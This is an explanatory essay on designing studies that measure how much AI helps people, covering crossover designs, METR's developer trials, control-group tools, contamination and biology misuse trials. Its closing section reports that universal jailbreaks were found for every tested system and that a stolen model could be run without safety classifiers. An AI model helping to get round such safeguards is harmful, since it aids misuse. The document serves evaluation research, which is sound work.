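Drug trials deal with carryover through a washout period, in which patients take neither treatment until the first drug has left the body. Penn State's lesson gives the example of waiting five or more half-lives, since about 3% of the drug remains after five. Researchers can't look up a half-life for knowledge, and the lesson names educational tests as a case where the first period may change people permanently. Li and colleagues say vaccines are unsuited to crossovers for the same reason.

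A week off may still let tiredness or annoyance fade, and participants will forget some details. But they may spend the week reading about the task or asking a chatbot about it at home.

A third period helps a little. Half the participants could work once with AI and then twice without it, and the other half once without AI and then twice with it. Penn State's *15.5*, a lesson on longer-lasting carryover, shows that ordinary carryover into the next period then cancels out, but a third of any difference in carryover that lasts two periods remains. If the 10 points in the invented case lasted that long and were worth as much with AI as without it, the estimate would be about 16.7 instead of 15, closer to the true 20. However, the trial would need a third matched task.

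### A coin toss for every task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) used a different form of within-person comparison. The study, run by METR, asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects, such as fixing bugs or adding features. It then randomly assigned each task, at close to even odds, to be done with AI allowed or without AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took about two hours each. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

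Before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, the developers estimated how long it would take under each condition. On average they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists 38%. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%, so asking people how much AI helped them is evidently a poor substitute for a control condition.

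The developers' forecasts, made before the tasks were randomly assigned, also helped correct for a chance difference in difficulty between the conditions. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown with AI, but the tasks in the AI condition were slightly harder according to the forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

Randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI also handles some kinds of carryover better than a two-period crossover does. In a crossover, people who start with AI always work without it next, so whatever they learn from AI always raises their scores without it. If each task is randomised separately, that learning is as likely to help on a later task with AI as on one without, and if it helps equally on both, it cancels out of the comparison. Ho and Min propose randomising again at each stage for a related reason, though they still advise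 against sequential designs where researchers can avoid them.

METR's study was less tightly controlled. The developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, and sometimes worked on several at once. Becker and colleagues say the effect of this is unclear. But developers who had known a project for five years probably learned little about it from any one two-hour task. They also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

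Compliance was good, with three breaches of the AI ban in 54 screen recordings. Developers left AI unused in 16.4% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. A greater limitation is that all 246 tasks came from only 16 developers. More tasks per developer would have provided more information about those 16 but little about anyone else.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. They contributed more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR does not trust either figure and believes the developers were probably gaining more than the experiment measured.

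A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

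In a hypothetical example, a developer has five small jobs that take an hour with or without AI, and five large ones that take four hours by hand and one hour with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the average from 2.5 hours to 1, a saving of 60%. If the developer submits only the small jobs, even a perfectly run experiment will show no saving.

That experiment would still give the right answer for the five tasks it included. Abandoning tasks after random assignment is worse, because it biases the comparison in the same way as dropout. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people give up on the longest tasks, work without AI looks quicker than it is.

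With the new tools, developers also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often did something else while an AI agent worked. Some said that the quality of the finished work also differed between conditions.

METR obtained data on hundreds of tasks even though some developers refused to take part, but the people and tasks most likely to show a large benefit were also the most likely to be missing. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the refusals, reporting that they prevented METR from repeating its study and that it published a survey instead.

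In medicine, by contrast, crossovers can attract volunteers. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* recommends them partly for this reason, because many patients dislike the chance of getting only a placebo and a crossover guarantees everyone the real treatment at some point. Patients typically can't get an experimental drug outside the trial, whereas programmers already have AI and would have to work without it for part of a crossover study.

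METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects more of them to refuse to join, and the design would have less statistical power.

### Would a crossover work for scientists?

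After Active Site published its trial with novices, one critic argued that AI would help trained scientists before it helped beginners, and that researchers should study scientists with a crossover design. Scientists are hard to recruit and differ widely. A specialist could be a postdoctoral researcher with three years of cell culture experience or a professor with twenty years of virology. The critic proposed grouping scientists by degree and years of experience. Each scientist would do one task with only the internet and a matched task with the internet and a language model, and half would start with the language model. The critic claimed that comparing each scientist's two results would entirely avoid the problem of differences between scientists.

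Having each participant work both with and without AI would reduce the imprecision caused by differences in ability. If scientists' scores vary widely but each person performs consistently, the correlation between each person's two scores (r) is high and a small trial can be precise. But scientists may also differ in how much AI helps them, and comparing people with themselves doesn't remove that variation. If AI adds 30 points for the postdoctoral researcher and none for the professor, the average depends on how many of each volunteer. Grouping participants by experience reveals such a pattern only if the groups are large enough. With 20 scientists, three levels of experience and four combinations of task and order, each cell would average fewer than two people.

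Carryover is the more serious objection, and its size depends on how AI helps. If a scientist already knows how to do a cloning task and the model merely saves her time in planning it and writing it up, she will return to her old speed without the model. Little carries over, so a crossover should work well. The critic's main worry, however, was about scientists held back by specific gaps in their knowledge. If a chatbot fills such a gap, the scientist still has the knowledge when she later works without AI. The trial would then tend to understate uplift in the cases that prompted the proposal.

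Matching the tasks is harder too. Two problems that are equally difficult for a molecular biologist may not be for a virologist. With four groups, unequal difficulty cancels on average, but it lowers the correlation between participants' scores on the two tasks, which is what makes the design worthwhile. One reader replied to the critic that about 100 scientists might be enough for ordinary randomisation to work. That is a lot of scientists, but their results would be free of carryover.

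Researchers with fewer participants could use METR's approach and give each scientist many short tasks on different subjects, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. Because the subjects differ, what a scientist learns on one task would help little with the next. One cohort in Zhang and colleagues' biology study similarly alternated between working with and without language models. This approach would not suit a project that takes weeks, and the researchers, not the participants, should choose the tasks and their order.

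### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on what participants could learn in the first period. If AI helps by teaching them something they will remember, separate groups are better. Separate groups are also better for long projects such as Active Site's eight weeks of laboratory work, because participants who had finished one project would no longer be beginners at any matched second project. Rare success is another reason to avoid a crossover. If 5% of people succeed in each condition, at least 90% fail in both, and comparing their two scores cannot show which condition is better.

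A crossover makes sense when participants are scarce, their abilities vary widely, and the tasks are routine enough to teach them little. Before choosing it, researchers should write down the largest difference in carryover they consider plausible, d, in points. On the assumptions used above, the crossover has the smaller typical error only while

N < 8σ²(1 + r)/d²

With a standard deviation of 20 points, r = 0.6 and d = 10, the limit is 51 participants, as found earlier. If d is 5, the limit rises to about 205. Nobody knows d exactly, but a pilot study or experience with similar tasks may at least show whether d is nearer 2 points or 20.

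Researchers who choose separate groups can recover some of the lost precision by testing everyone without AI before assignment and adjusting for their scores. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the final scores, the adjustment reduces the variance by 36%, so about 64 people give the same precision as 100 would without it. A crossover would reduce the required sample size much more, but some participants would have to work without AI after getting used to it in the trial.

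Researchers who run a crossover should report the first period separately, which only 19% of the glaucoma trials did. With 20 people, a comparison within the first period will be imprecise, but carryover can't have affected it.

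## What should the control group be allowed to use?

The uplift a trial measures depends on what the control group uses, even if the AI group's results stay the same. Suppose 25% of novices complete a task with a chatbot and the internet, and 10% complete it with the internet alone. The chatbot adds 15 percentage points. If the researchers give the control group only a printed task sheet, perhaps 1% succeed, and the chatbot seems to add 24 points. If the control group has the internet but half of its members secretly use the chatbot, about 17.5% succeed, and the chatbot seems to add only 7.5 points.

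Ordinary tools matter a great deal in real trials too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants in both arms of Active Site's laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. More than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture. If the team had blocked videos for that arm alone, it would probably have found a wider gap between the arms and credited it to the chatbots. Researchers can also understate AI's benefit. Zhang and colleagues may have done so by giving everyone the key paper for their long virology problem, which participants could otherwise have used AI to find.

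Time is a resource as well. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, but the specialists they compared them with had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with language models beat those specialists on three of four tests. The specialists could consult anything except language models and colleagues, but some would presumably have scored higher with more time.

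### Total and marginal effects

Researchers who give the control group plenty of time and good tools still have to decide whether those tools should include AI. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with only the internet, 18% with the internet and existing AI, and 25% with the internet, existing AI and a new model.

The total effect compares the new model with no AI (25% − 10% = 15 percentage points). The marginal effect compares it with the AI already available (25% − 18% = 7 points). The other 8 points come from existing AI and would remain if the developer never released the new model. As risk ratios, the total effect is 2.5 and the marginal effect is about 1.4, so two accurate headlines about the same model could give very different impressions.

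A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the marginal effect, because that is the 7-point change the release would cause. A government deciding how much to spend on defences against misuse needs the total effect, which is how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do.

When several developers offer similar models, the marginal effect of each model can be zero even if together they raise success. Suppose companies A and B each offer a model that raises success from 10% to 25%, and that having both is no better than having one. If A withdraws its model, people use B's and still succeed 25% of the time, so the marginal effect of A's model is zero. The same is true of B's. Each company could truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, yet success would fall by 15 percentage points if both withdrew. Marginal effects are therefore a poor guide to what developers, or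 a regulator acting on all of them, could achieve together.

The usual definition of an uplift study doesn't specify which effect the study measures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition that compares AI access with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". When few people used chatbots, this comparison measured the total effect. Now that the status quo includes chatbots for many people, it measures something closer to the marginal effect, although the definition's example is still "internet search".

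### A trial with three arms

Researchers can estimate both effects in one trial by randomly assigning participants to three arms: internet only, internet with existing AI, and internet with existing AI and the new model. The last arm should include existing AI because people who gain access to a new model can still use the old ones, and may well check one model's answers against another's.

Comparing the new-model arm with the internet arm gives the total effect, and comparing it with the existing-AI arm gives the marginal effect. Comparing the internet and existing-AI arms shows what existing AI already contributes. The arms must run at the same time. If a team reused the internet arm from last year's study, it would lose the benefit of randomisation, and the participants would differ in more than their tools. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that even the same people would perform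 differently six months later, because they would have become more familiar with language models.

The drawback is that measuring the marginal effect requires a much larger trial. In the invented case, researchers need roughly 100 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the total effect of 15 points at the conventional 5% significance level. They need roughly 540 per arm to have the same chance of detecting the marginal effect of 7 points, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference. With only 100 per arm, they would have less than one chance in four of detecting the marginal effect. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants in total, so researchers could learn little from a typical study about a marginal effect of this size, even if they split everyone into just two arms.

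Researchers who want both figures should put most of their participants in the two AI arms, because the difference between them is smaller. Both estimates use the new-model arm, so if chance puts unusually able people in it, both effects will look too large. The second estimate therefore does not independently confirm the first.

### Choosing the comparison

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about control groups that could use resources ranging from basic internet search to alternative software and human experts. Each of these options suits a different research question.

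Using an internet-only control group lets a study estimate the total effect of AI access. It also makes studies easier to compare, because "no AI" means roughly the same thing from year to year, while "existing AI" changes every few months. Its weakness is that fewer and fewer people work without AI, so the result is a gain over conditions that many participants no longer work under.

To measure the marginal effect, researchers could give the control group the developer's previous model. This is convenient because the developer already has it, but the company could later withdraw that model or add safeguards to it. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is a firmer comparison because nobody can recall the copies and users can remove many of the safeguards. It therefore represents the help an attacker would still have if every company closed its chatbot. A novice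 may struggle to run a large open-weight model, so researchers should say whether they set it up for the participants. They should also treat safeguards the same way in both AI arms. If the existing model refuses half the questions and the researchers have switched off refusals in the new one, the difference between the arms will reflect refusals as well as ability.

A human adviser is the least practical choice, but it may be the most informative one for some claims. People often compare chatbots with having an expert on call, and a study with only an internet control can't test that comparison. Suppose 30% of novices succeed with a specialist to consult, 25% with AI and 10% with only the internet. AI then provides three quarters of the specialist's benefit over the internet alone (15 of 20 percentage points). Advisers vary in knowledge and patience, so researchers would need several of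 them, and their analysis would have to account for participants who share an adviser tending to succeed or fail together. An adviser is also misleading as the only control in a misuse study, because a lone attacker may not know any virologists and could alarm one by asking. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding an adviser arm alongside the internet-only control.

### Tools available in 2021

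Another option is to measure every model against the tools available in one particular year. OpenAI does this in its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model crosses the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

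The framework is stricter about the date in some places than in others. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause the harm with existing tools and without advanced AI. That criterion mentions 2021 only as an example of a cut-off. For AI that speeds up AI research, the reference year is 2024. The High threshold for cybersecurity gives no year and refers to "existing bottlenecks", which presumably means those that exist at the time of the assessment.

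OpenAI has since repeated the 2021 wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The phrase defines the second of the document's three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, with no year attached. When it published the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. The wording may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify a new model.

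The 2021 baseline predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so uplift measured against it is close to a total effect. Trials can only approximate this baseline. Researchers can block AI tools, but the control group will still find papers, videos and web pages published since 2021, some of them made with AI. Researchers could limit searches to older pages, but they can't remove what participants have already learned from chatbots. Today's internet-only control group is therefore probably somewhat stronger than its 2021 equivalent, so a trial that uses it will tend to understate uplift relative to 2021.

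OpenAI's definition also includes the word "unlimited", so a control group with a tight deadline or without access to journals doesn't meet it. A trial with such a group could make a model appear to cross the threshold when it has not.

### The boiling frog

A fixed baseline protects against what one of RAND's interviewees called the "boiling frog" problem. If researchers compare each model only with the one before, a series of small steps can add up to a large change that no single study reports. Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards whenever a model adds at least 10 percentage points to novices' success rate. If each of five releases adds 4 points, the rate rises from 10% to 30% without any release reaching that threshold.

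| Release | Success rate | Gain over previous release | Gain over internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

The third release triggers the safeguards when the baseline is fixed, but no release triggers them when the baseline moves, even though by the end novices succeed three times as often as they did without AI.

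The sample sizes required make this worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a single 4-point step, a trial would need from about 1,000 people per arm for the first step to about 2,000 for the last. Smaller trials would mostly be inconclusive, and a careless reader could take five inconclusive results in a row as good evidence that nothing had changed.

A fixed baseline eventually stops distinguishing between models. Once novices score 15 points higher with ordinary chatbots than with the tools of 2021, every competent new model will show an uplift of at least 15 points, even one that adds nothing to what people already have. Paskov and colleagues therefore warn against outdated baselines as well as drifting ones.

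The control condition, which is the comparison group within a study, is often confused with the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing results across studies. A trial could use existing AI as its control and still report against a fixed baseline by adding its result to those of earlier trials. If one trial finds that existing AI adds 8 points over the internet, and a later one finds that a new model adds 7 points over existing AI, the new model's estimated gain over the internet is 15 points. This sum carries the uncertainty of both trials, and it makes sense only if their tasks and participants were similar. Including a small internet-only arm in every new trial is a more reliable way to measure against the fixed baseline.

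Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that the field adopt standard sets of control tools for common settings, and that every study describe which earlier technology the AI is replacing. With a standard set, researchers would not have to guess whether two "internet-only" groups could use the same online tools.

### Inside an internet arm

Active Site's trial shows how many decisions the phrase "internet only" conceals. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists the rules type by type:

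| Resource | Internet arm |
|---|---|
| Search engines and image search | Allowed, without AI summaries |
| Ordinary websites and videos | Allowed |
| Scientific databases and preprints | Allowed |
| Online courses and textbooks | Allowed |
| Question sites, forums and social media | Reading only |
| Chatrooms, messaging and email | Blocked |
| All known tools based on language models | Blocked |

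Participants in both arms worked only during study hours, on Chromebooks and smartphones that the team supplied, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. The AI arm could use everything in the table that the internet arm could, plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither arm could use AI tools from other companies, including Reddit Answers, an AI feature on a forum that participants were otherwise allowed to read. A list of banned chatbots would miss a feature like that, so researchers also have to check the permitted sites for AI.

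The ban on asking questions is the most debatable rule. The team imposed it to model a novice working without live help from other people. But a real novice without AI could post a question on a forum and perhaps get a good answer by the next morning. Under Active Site's rules, only the AI arm could ask questions and get answers suited to its own problem, so some of the measured effect may come simply from being able to ask. The rule is reasonable if the study is meant to represent a secretive attacker, who might avoid public forums, but it would make the control condition too weak in a study of students or ordinary laboratory staff.

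In a study from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Zhang and colleagues used lighter restrictions. They told control participants not to use language models and to search with Google's "Web" tab, which omits the AI-written summaries that otherwise appear above the results. The study platform recorded every call to the models it hosted, but the researchers could not rule out that participants used a chatbot elsewhere. They thought this unlikely because most of the people doing the written tasks were staff working in person for an hourly wage that did not depend on their scores. This reason applies to the written tasks, which ten people did, but not to the programming tasks, which the other 47 did.

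The lighter rules cost less and disturb participants less, but they depend on participants following them. Someone who forgets to click the "Web" tab gets an AI summary without meaning to cheat, and the platform's log won't record it.

### Is search without AI still realistic?

A control group limited to search without AI probably doesn't reflect how people look things up in 2026. In 2025, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study already had to choose a special tab to avoid the AI summaries that search showed by default. What counts as AI also keeps changing. One of RAND's interviewees said that some of the technology in any control group "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". Search engines, translation tools and spelling checkers all rely on machine learning, and nobody proposes removing them from the control group.

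An unrealistic control condition can be right for measuring the total effect, which compares the world with AI to a world without it. The world without AI no longer exists, so researchers have to recreate it and should block AI summaries thoroughly. They should leave the summaries on when measuring the marginal effect, because the summaries are part of what people already have.

Leaving the summaries on and calling the result a total effect would be a mistake. Suppose they raise the success rate of the internet arm in the invented case from 10% to 12%. The new model would then seem to add 13 points instead of 15, because the researchers would have counted 2 points of AI's effect as an effect of the internet. Researchers with enough participants for a third arm could run two control arms, one with search stripped of AI and one with the internet as people ordinarily find it, including free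 chatbots. The arm without AI will be harder to fill if the people who gain most from AI refuse to give it up, as some of METR's software developers did.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI they agreed not to use. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected far more cheating in these studies than in drug trials, because anyone can open a chatbot.

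Let p₀ be the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, so that the true effect is p₁ − p₀. Suppose a share c of the control group uses AI and gets the full benefit. The control group's success rate is then

(1 − c)p₀ + c·p₁

and the measured effect is

p₁ − [(1 − c)p₀ + c·p₁] = (1 − c)(p₁ − p₀)

With p₀ = 10% and p₁ = 25%, the effect shrinks as follows.

| Share of controls using AI | Control success rate | Measured effect |
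|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 15 points |
| 5% | 10.75% | 14.25 points |
| 20% | 13% | 12 points |
| 50% | 17.5% | 7.5 points |

If researchers know the contamination rate c, they can recover the true effect by dividing the measured effect by 1 − c. With 20% contamination, a measured effect of 12 implies a true effect of 12 / 0.8 = 15. This correction widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so the trial needs roughly 56% more participants to be as precise as one without contamination.

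The formula assumes that the people who cheat are typical of the control group, but they may not be. Suppose AI makes the difference between failure and success for 15 people in every 100 and changes nothing for the rest, and that 10% of the control group uses it secretly. The formula gives a measured effect of 13.5 points. But if all the cheaters are among the people whom AI helps, the control group's success rate rises by 10 points, to 20%, and the measured effect is only 5 points. If all of them would have succeeded anyway, the measured effect stays at 15 points. People probably cheat most when they are stuck, which suggests that cheating could shrink the measured effect by more than the formula implies, though some of them will be stuck on problems that AI can't solve.

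Partial use reduces the measured effect less than full use does. If contaminated participants get only a fraction b of the benefit, the measured effect is (1 − bc) times the true one. The same formula applies to trials of unreleased models, because control participants can secretly use only the weaker AI that is already available. In the three-arm example, if 20% of the internet arm used existing AI, its success rate would rise from 10% to 11.6% and the measured total effect would fall from 15 points to 13.4. The marginal effect would remain at 7 points, since both arms in that comparison are allowed existing AI and the control arm can't access the new model.

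In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted using AI for help with the study, by their own estimate in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Excluding them changed none of the team's conclusions. Even if all four had received the full benefit of AI, they would have made up only 5.3% of the arm, and a true effect of 15 points would have appeared as 14.2.

Other participants in the internet arm may have used AI without reporting it. Hidden use of the kind in the formula shrinks an effect but never reverses it, so it would not explain why the internet arm came out slightly ahead on the primary outcome. It would make the trial less able to rule out a benefit. The upper end of the confidence interval was 6.9 points in favour of AI, and if 20% of the internet arm had secretly received the full benefit of AI, that limit would correspond to a true effect of about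 8.6 points.

### Keeping the control group away from AI

Supplying participants' devices is the most direct way to keep the control group from using AI. Active Site blocked AI on both the devices and the network, so participants would have had to get past both blocks to use it. But the sessions took up only 156 hours of the eight weeks, and participants had their own phones and computers the rest of the time. Active Site therefore had to trust them to follow the ban on home study. A trial held in a supervised room over one afternoon hardly has this problem, but it can't test anything that takes weeks to learn.

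Researchers can monitor how participants use the supplied devices. Active Site's software, for example, recorded which applications and windows participants had open and for how long. Some practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers remove participants caught using AI. Removing them from the main analysis can bias the result in the same way as dropout, so it is safer to use intention-to-treat there and report separately how the result changes when violators are excluded.

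An amnesty survey can reveal cheating that no device records. After the trial, researchers ask participants whether they broke the rules and promise not to penalise them for admitting it. This works only if participants believe the promise, so researchers should pay them before the survey, and preferably someone other than their supervisor should ask the questions. The answers give an estimate of c for the correction above, which is best treated as a minimum because people have some reason to hide cheating and hardly any to invent it. The survey should also ask how often people used AI and for which task, because a question about the hours before a deadline is more useful than one about the first day.

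Several of RAND's interviewees wanted researchers to rely on incentives as well as detection. A prize for the best result gives control participants a reason to open a chatbot, while an hourly wage does not. Active Site paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol, which presumably meant staying to the end rather than succeeding at the tasks. But people on a flat wage may not try as hard as an attacker would. Researchers who want to pay for performance should probably do so only for results that participants produce in the room under supervision.

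## How do the task and the kind of AI access change the result?

Two studies of AI and biology novices, both released in February 2026, reported seemingly opposite results. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (probably an odds ratio) on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Active Site's eight-week trial found no significant gain in laboratory work. Both studies used leading models of mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain much of the gap. However, the studies differed in their tasks, participants, working hours and terms of AI use.

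There was good reason to expect AI access to help with lab work, because OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) notes. But answering questions is only part of the work. A person who wants a result in biology has to find information, turn it into a plan, carry out the plan by hand, and work out what went wrong when it fails. Every task that researchers have used covers only some of these steps.

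### Written plans

Participants in early studies mostly had to produce text. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND had teams role-play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans for viability, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The study had only about a dozen teams and used models from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

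A written plan shows whether people can gather information and order it sensibly, but not whether they could carry out the plan. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the gap between describing a biological threat and making one "large", especially for people without relevant expertise.

A plan's score also depends on who marks it, and AI changes how people write. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear, and the share set out as step-by-step lists was 22 percentage points higher. A marker who treats length and neat steps as signs of quality would score the AI group higher for its style.

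Trying a plan out in a laboratory avoids this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar and describes its work in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of model testing. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, and that AISI tested this in a real laboratory.

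That is better evidence than a score for an untested plan. But the figure still measures people's success at writing a protocol, and someone who writes a good one may not be able to follow it. Transformer also gives no success rates, so the ratio could reflect a small or large gain in percentage points.

### Questions and coding problems

Zhang and colleagues' study included two experiments, both using tasks with answers that could be checked. In the first, ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. In the second, 47 other people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding and problem-solving tasks. Each worked in only one condition and typically did one task.

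The two groups covered eight sets of tasks. The group of ten did six, which were tests on virology, human pathogens, molecular biology, general biology and laboratory research, plus the biology-related part of Humanity's Last Exam. The group of 47 did the other two, a long virology design problem and a set of biological coding tasks. Tasks could last up to 13 hours, and participants recorded their best answer and their confidence at regular intervals so the researchers could follow progress as well as the final score.

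People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the virology test, the average score was 0.05 without AI and 0.28 with it. On one of the coding tasks it was 0.17 without AI and 0.78 with it, the largest difference in the study.

The size of some of these gains owes a good deal to the scoring. On three of the tests, each question listed several statements, and participants had to pick out all the true ones to get the mark. Suppose a question has five statements, and a novice judges each one correctly 60% of the time without AI and 80% of the time with it. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

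without AI: 0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

with AI: 0.8⁵ ≈ 32.8%

That is a fourfold gain, although the novice's judgement of any single statement improved by only a third. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit, and results on it were also better with AI at every checkpoint. The scoring rule therefore changes the size of the gain, including the fourfold figure, but not its direction.

Active Site's primary outcome worked in the same way, because participants had to complete three laboratory tasks to count as a success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that the chance of doing so is the product of the chances for each task. If AI raised success at each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the combined rate would almost double, from 6.4% to 12.5%. But successes that rare are hard to compare when each person supplies only one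 result. Zhang and colleagues' ten participants each answered many questions, so the researchers had far more results to compare.

They also had far fewer people. Six of the eight task sets used the same ten participants, and the other 47 were spread over several tasks and two conditions, leaving a handful of people in each comparison. The result is good evidence that AI helped these people with these questions, but weaker evidence of how much the benefit varies between novices.

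The assignment method was also weaker than in Active Site's trial. The ten participants alternated between working with and without AI by a fixed rule, so each could predict whether the next task would come with AI. They also chose their own tasks from a shared list, under instructions to work on whichever test had the fewest completed answers. A participant due to work without AI could in principle have put off a test that looked hard. The tests' code names and the selection rule made this difficult, but randomly assigning AI access after each task was chosen would have prevented it. Tasks done with AI may also have helped participants on later tasks without it, which would make the measured gain too small.

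A few participants found questions from two of the tests online. The researchers stopped collecting answers for Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other test, where few questions had leaked. Online answers could make AI look less useful if a control participant finds them, or more useful if an AI tool finds them by searching the web.

None of this is likely to account for a gain as large as the one on the virology test. It is harder to say what a gain on such a test means. SecureBio designed the molecular biology test, for example, to measure help with methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. The test covers practical techniques and troubleshooting, but entirely in text. Each question describes a problem that a novice in the laboratory would first have to notice.

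### Work at the bench

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task. They had to get the bacterium *E. coli* to take up a supplied piece of DNA and make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The researchers randomly assigned five people to use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five to use the internet alone. People could continue to the next day only if the previous day's work had succeeded. The results on the first attempt were:

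| Stage | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4 of 5 succeeded | 5 of 5 succeeded |
| Day 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Day 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |

Three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four and two, although the paper gives three for the control group, which doesn't fit its own account. With groups this small, one lucky or careful person can change the result. Specialists also stepped in when anyone got stuck, sometimes by helping to write another prompt, so neither group worked unaided.

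The pilot is more useful for what the researchers learned about tasks. They argue that a good task has high "resolution", meaning that hardly anyone can do it without AI. If most of the control group succeeds, AI has little room to improve on that. But a task can also be too hard. In Active Site's trial, only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. When nearly everyone fails, even with AI, the result can hide an improvement. Researchers want a task that people can do with AI but rarely without it, and they can't know whether a task has the right difficulty until they have tried it on people.

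Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest a partial solution to this, which is to split a procedure into segments and let every participant attempt every segment, even after failing the one before. In their pilot, four of the five control participants never reached the third day on their first attempt, so the pilot offers almost no evidence about whether AI helps with that day's work. But a segmented trial no longer measures whether anyone can complete the whole procedure, since somebody else supplies the working materials for each stage.

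Physical work also reveals errors that a written test would miss. In an early version of the pilot, volunteers used ChatGPT with video and sound, and they repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem went away when the researchers switched to o1 and text, but some users then complained that the answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work.

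AISI also has bench results, and Transformer quotes its report as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". The quoted sentence does not show uplift, because it gives no success rate for people without AI. Novices can succeed at some laboratory tasks without a chatbot, as more than half of Active Site's internet arm did with cell culture.

### Safeguards on or off

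Researchers also have to decide what kind of AI access to give participants, and in a study of misuse the safeguards matter most. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block the harmful ones. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the Active Site team reports that its models ran without safety classifiers. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards in place.

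Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with the internet alone, 13% with a model that has its safeguards on, and 25% with the same model when they are off. A trial with safeguards on would find an uplift of 3 percentage points. If somebody then published a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak), the uplift could rise to 15 points without any change to the model. This is a realistic concern, since AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to Transformer. Someone who stole the model could also run it without its safety classifiers.

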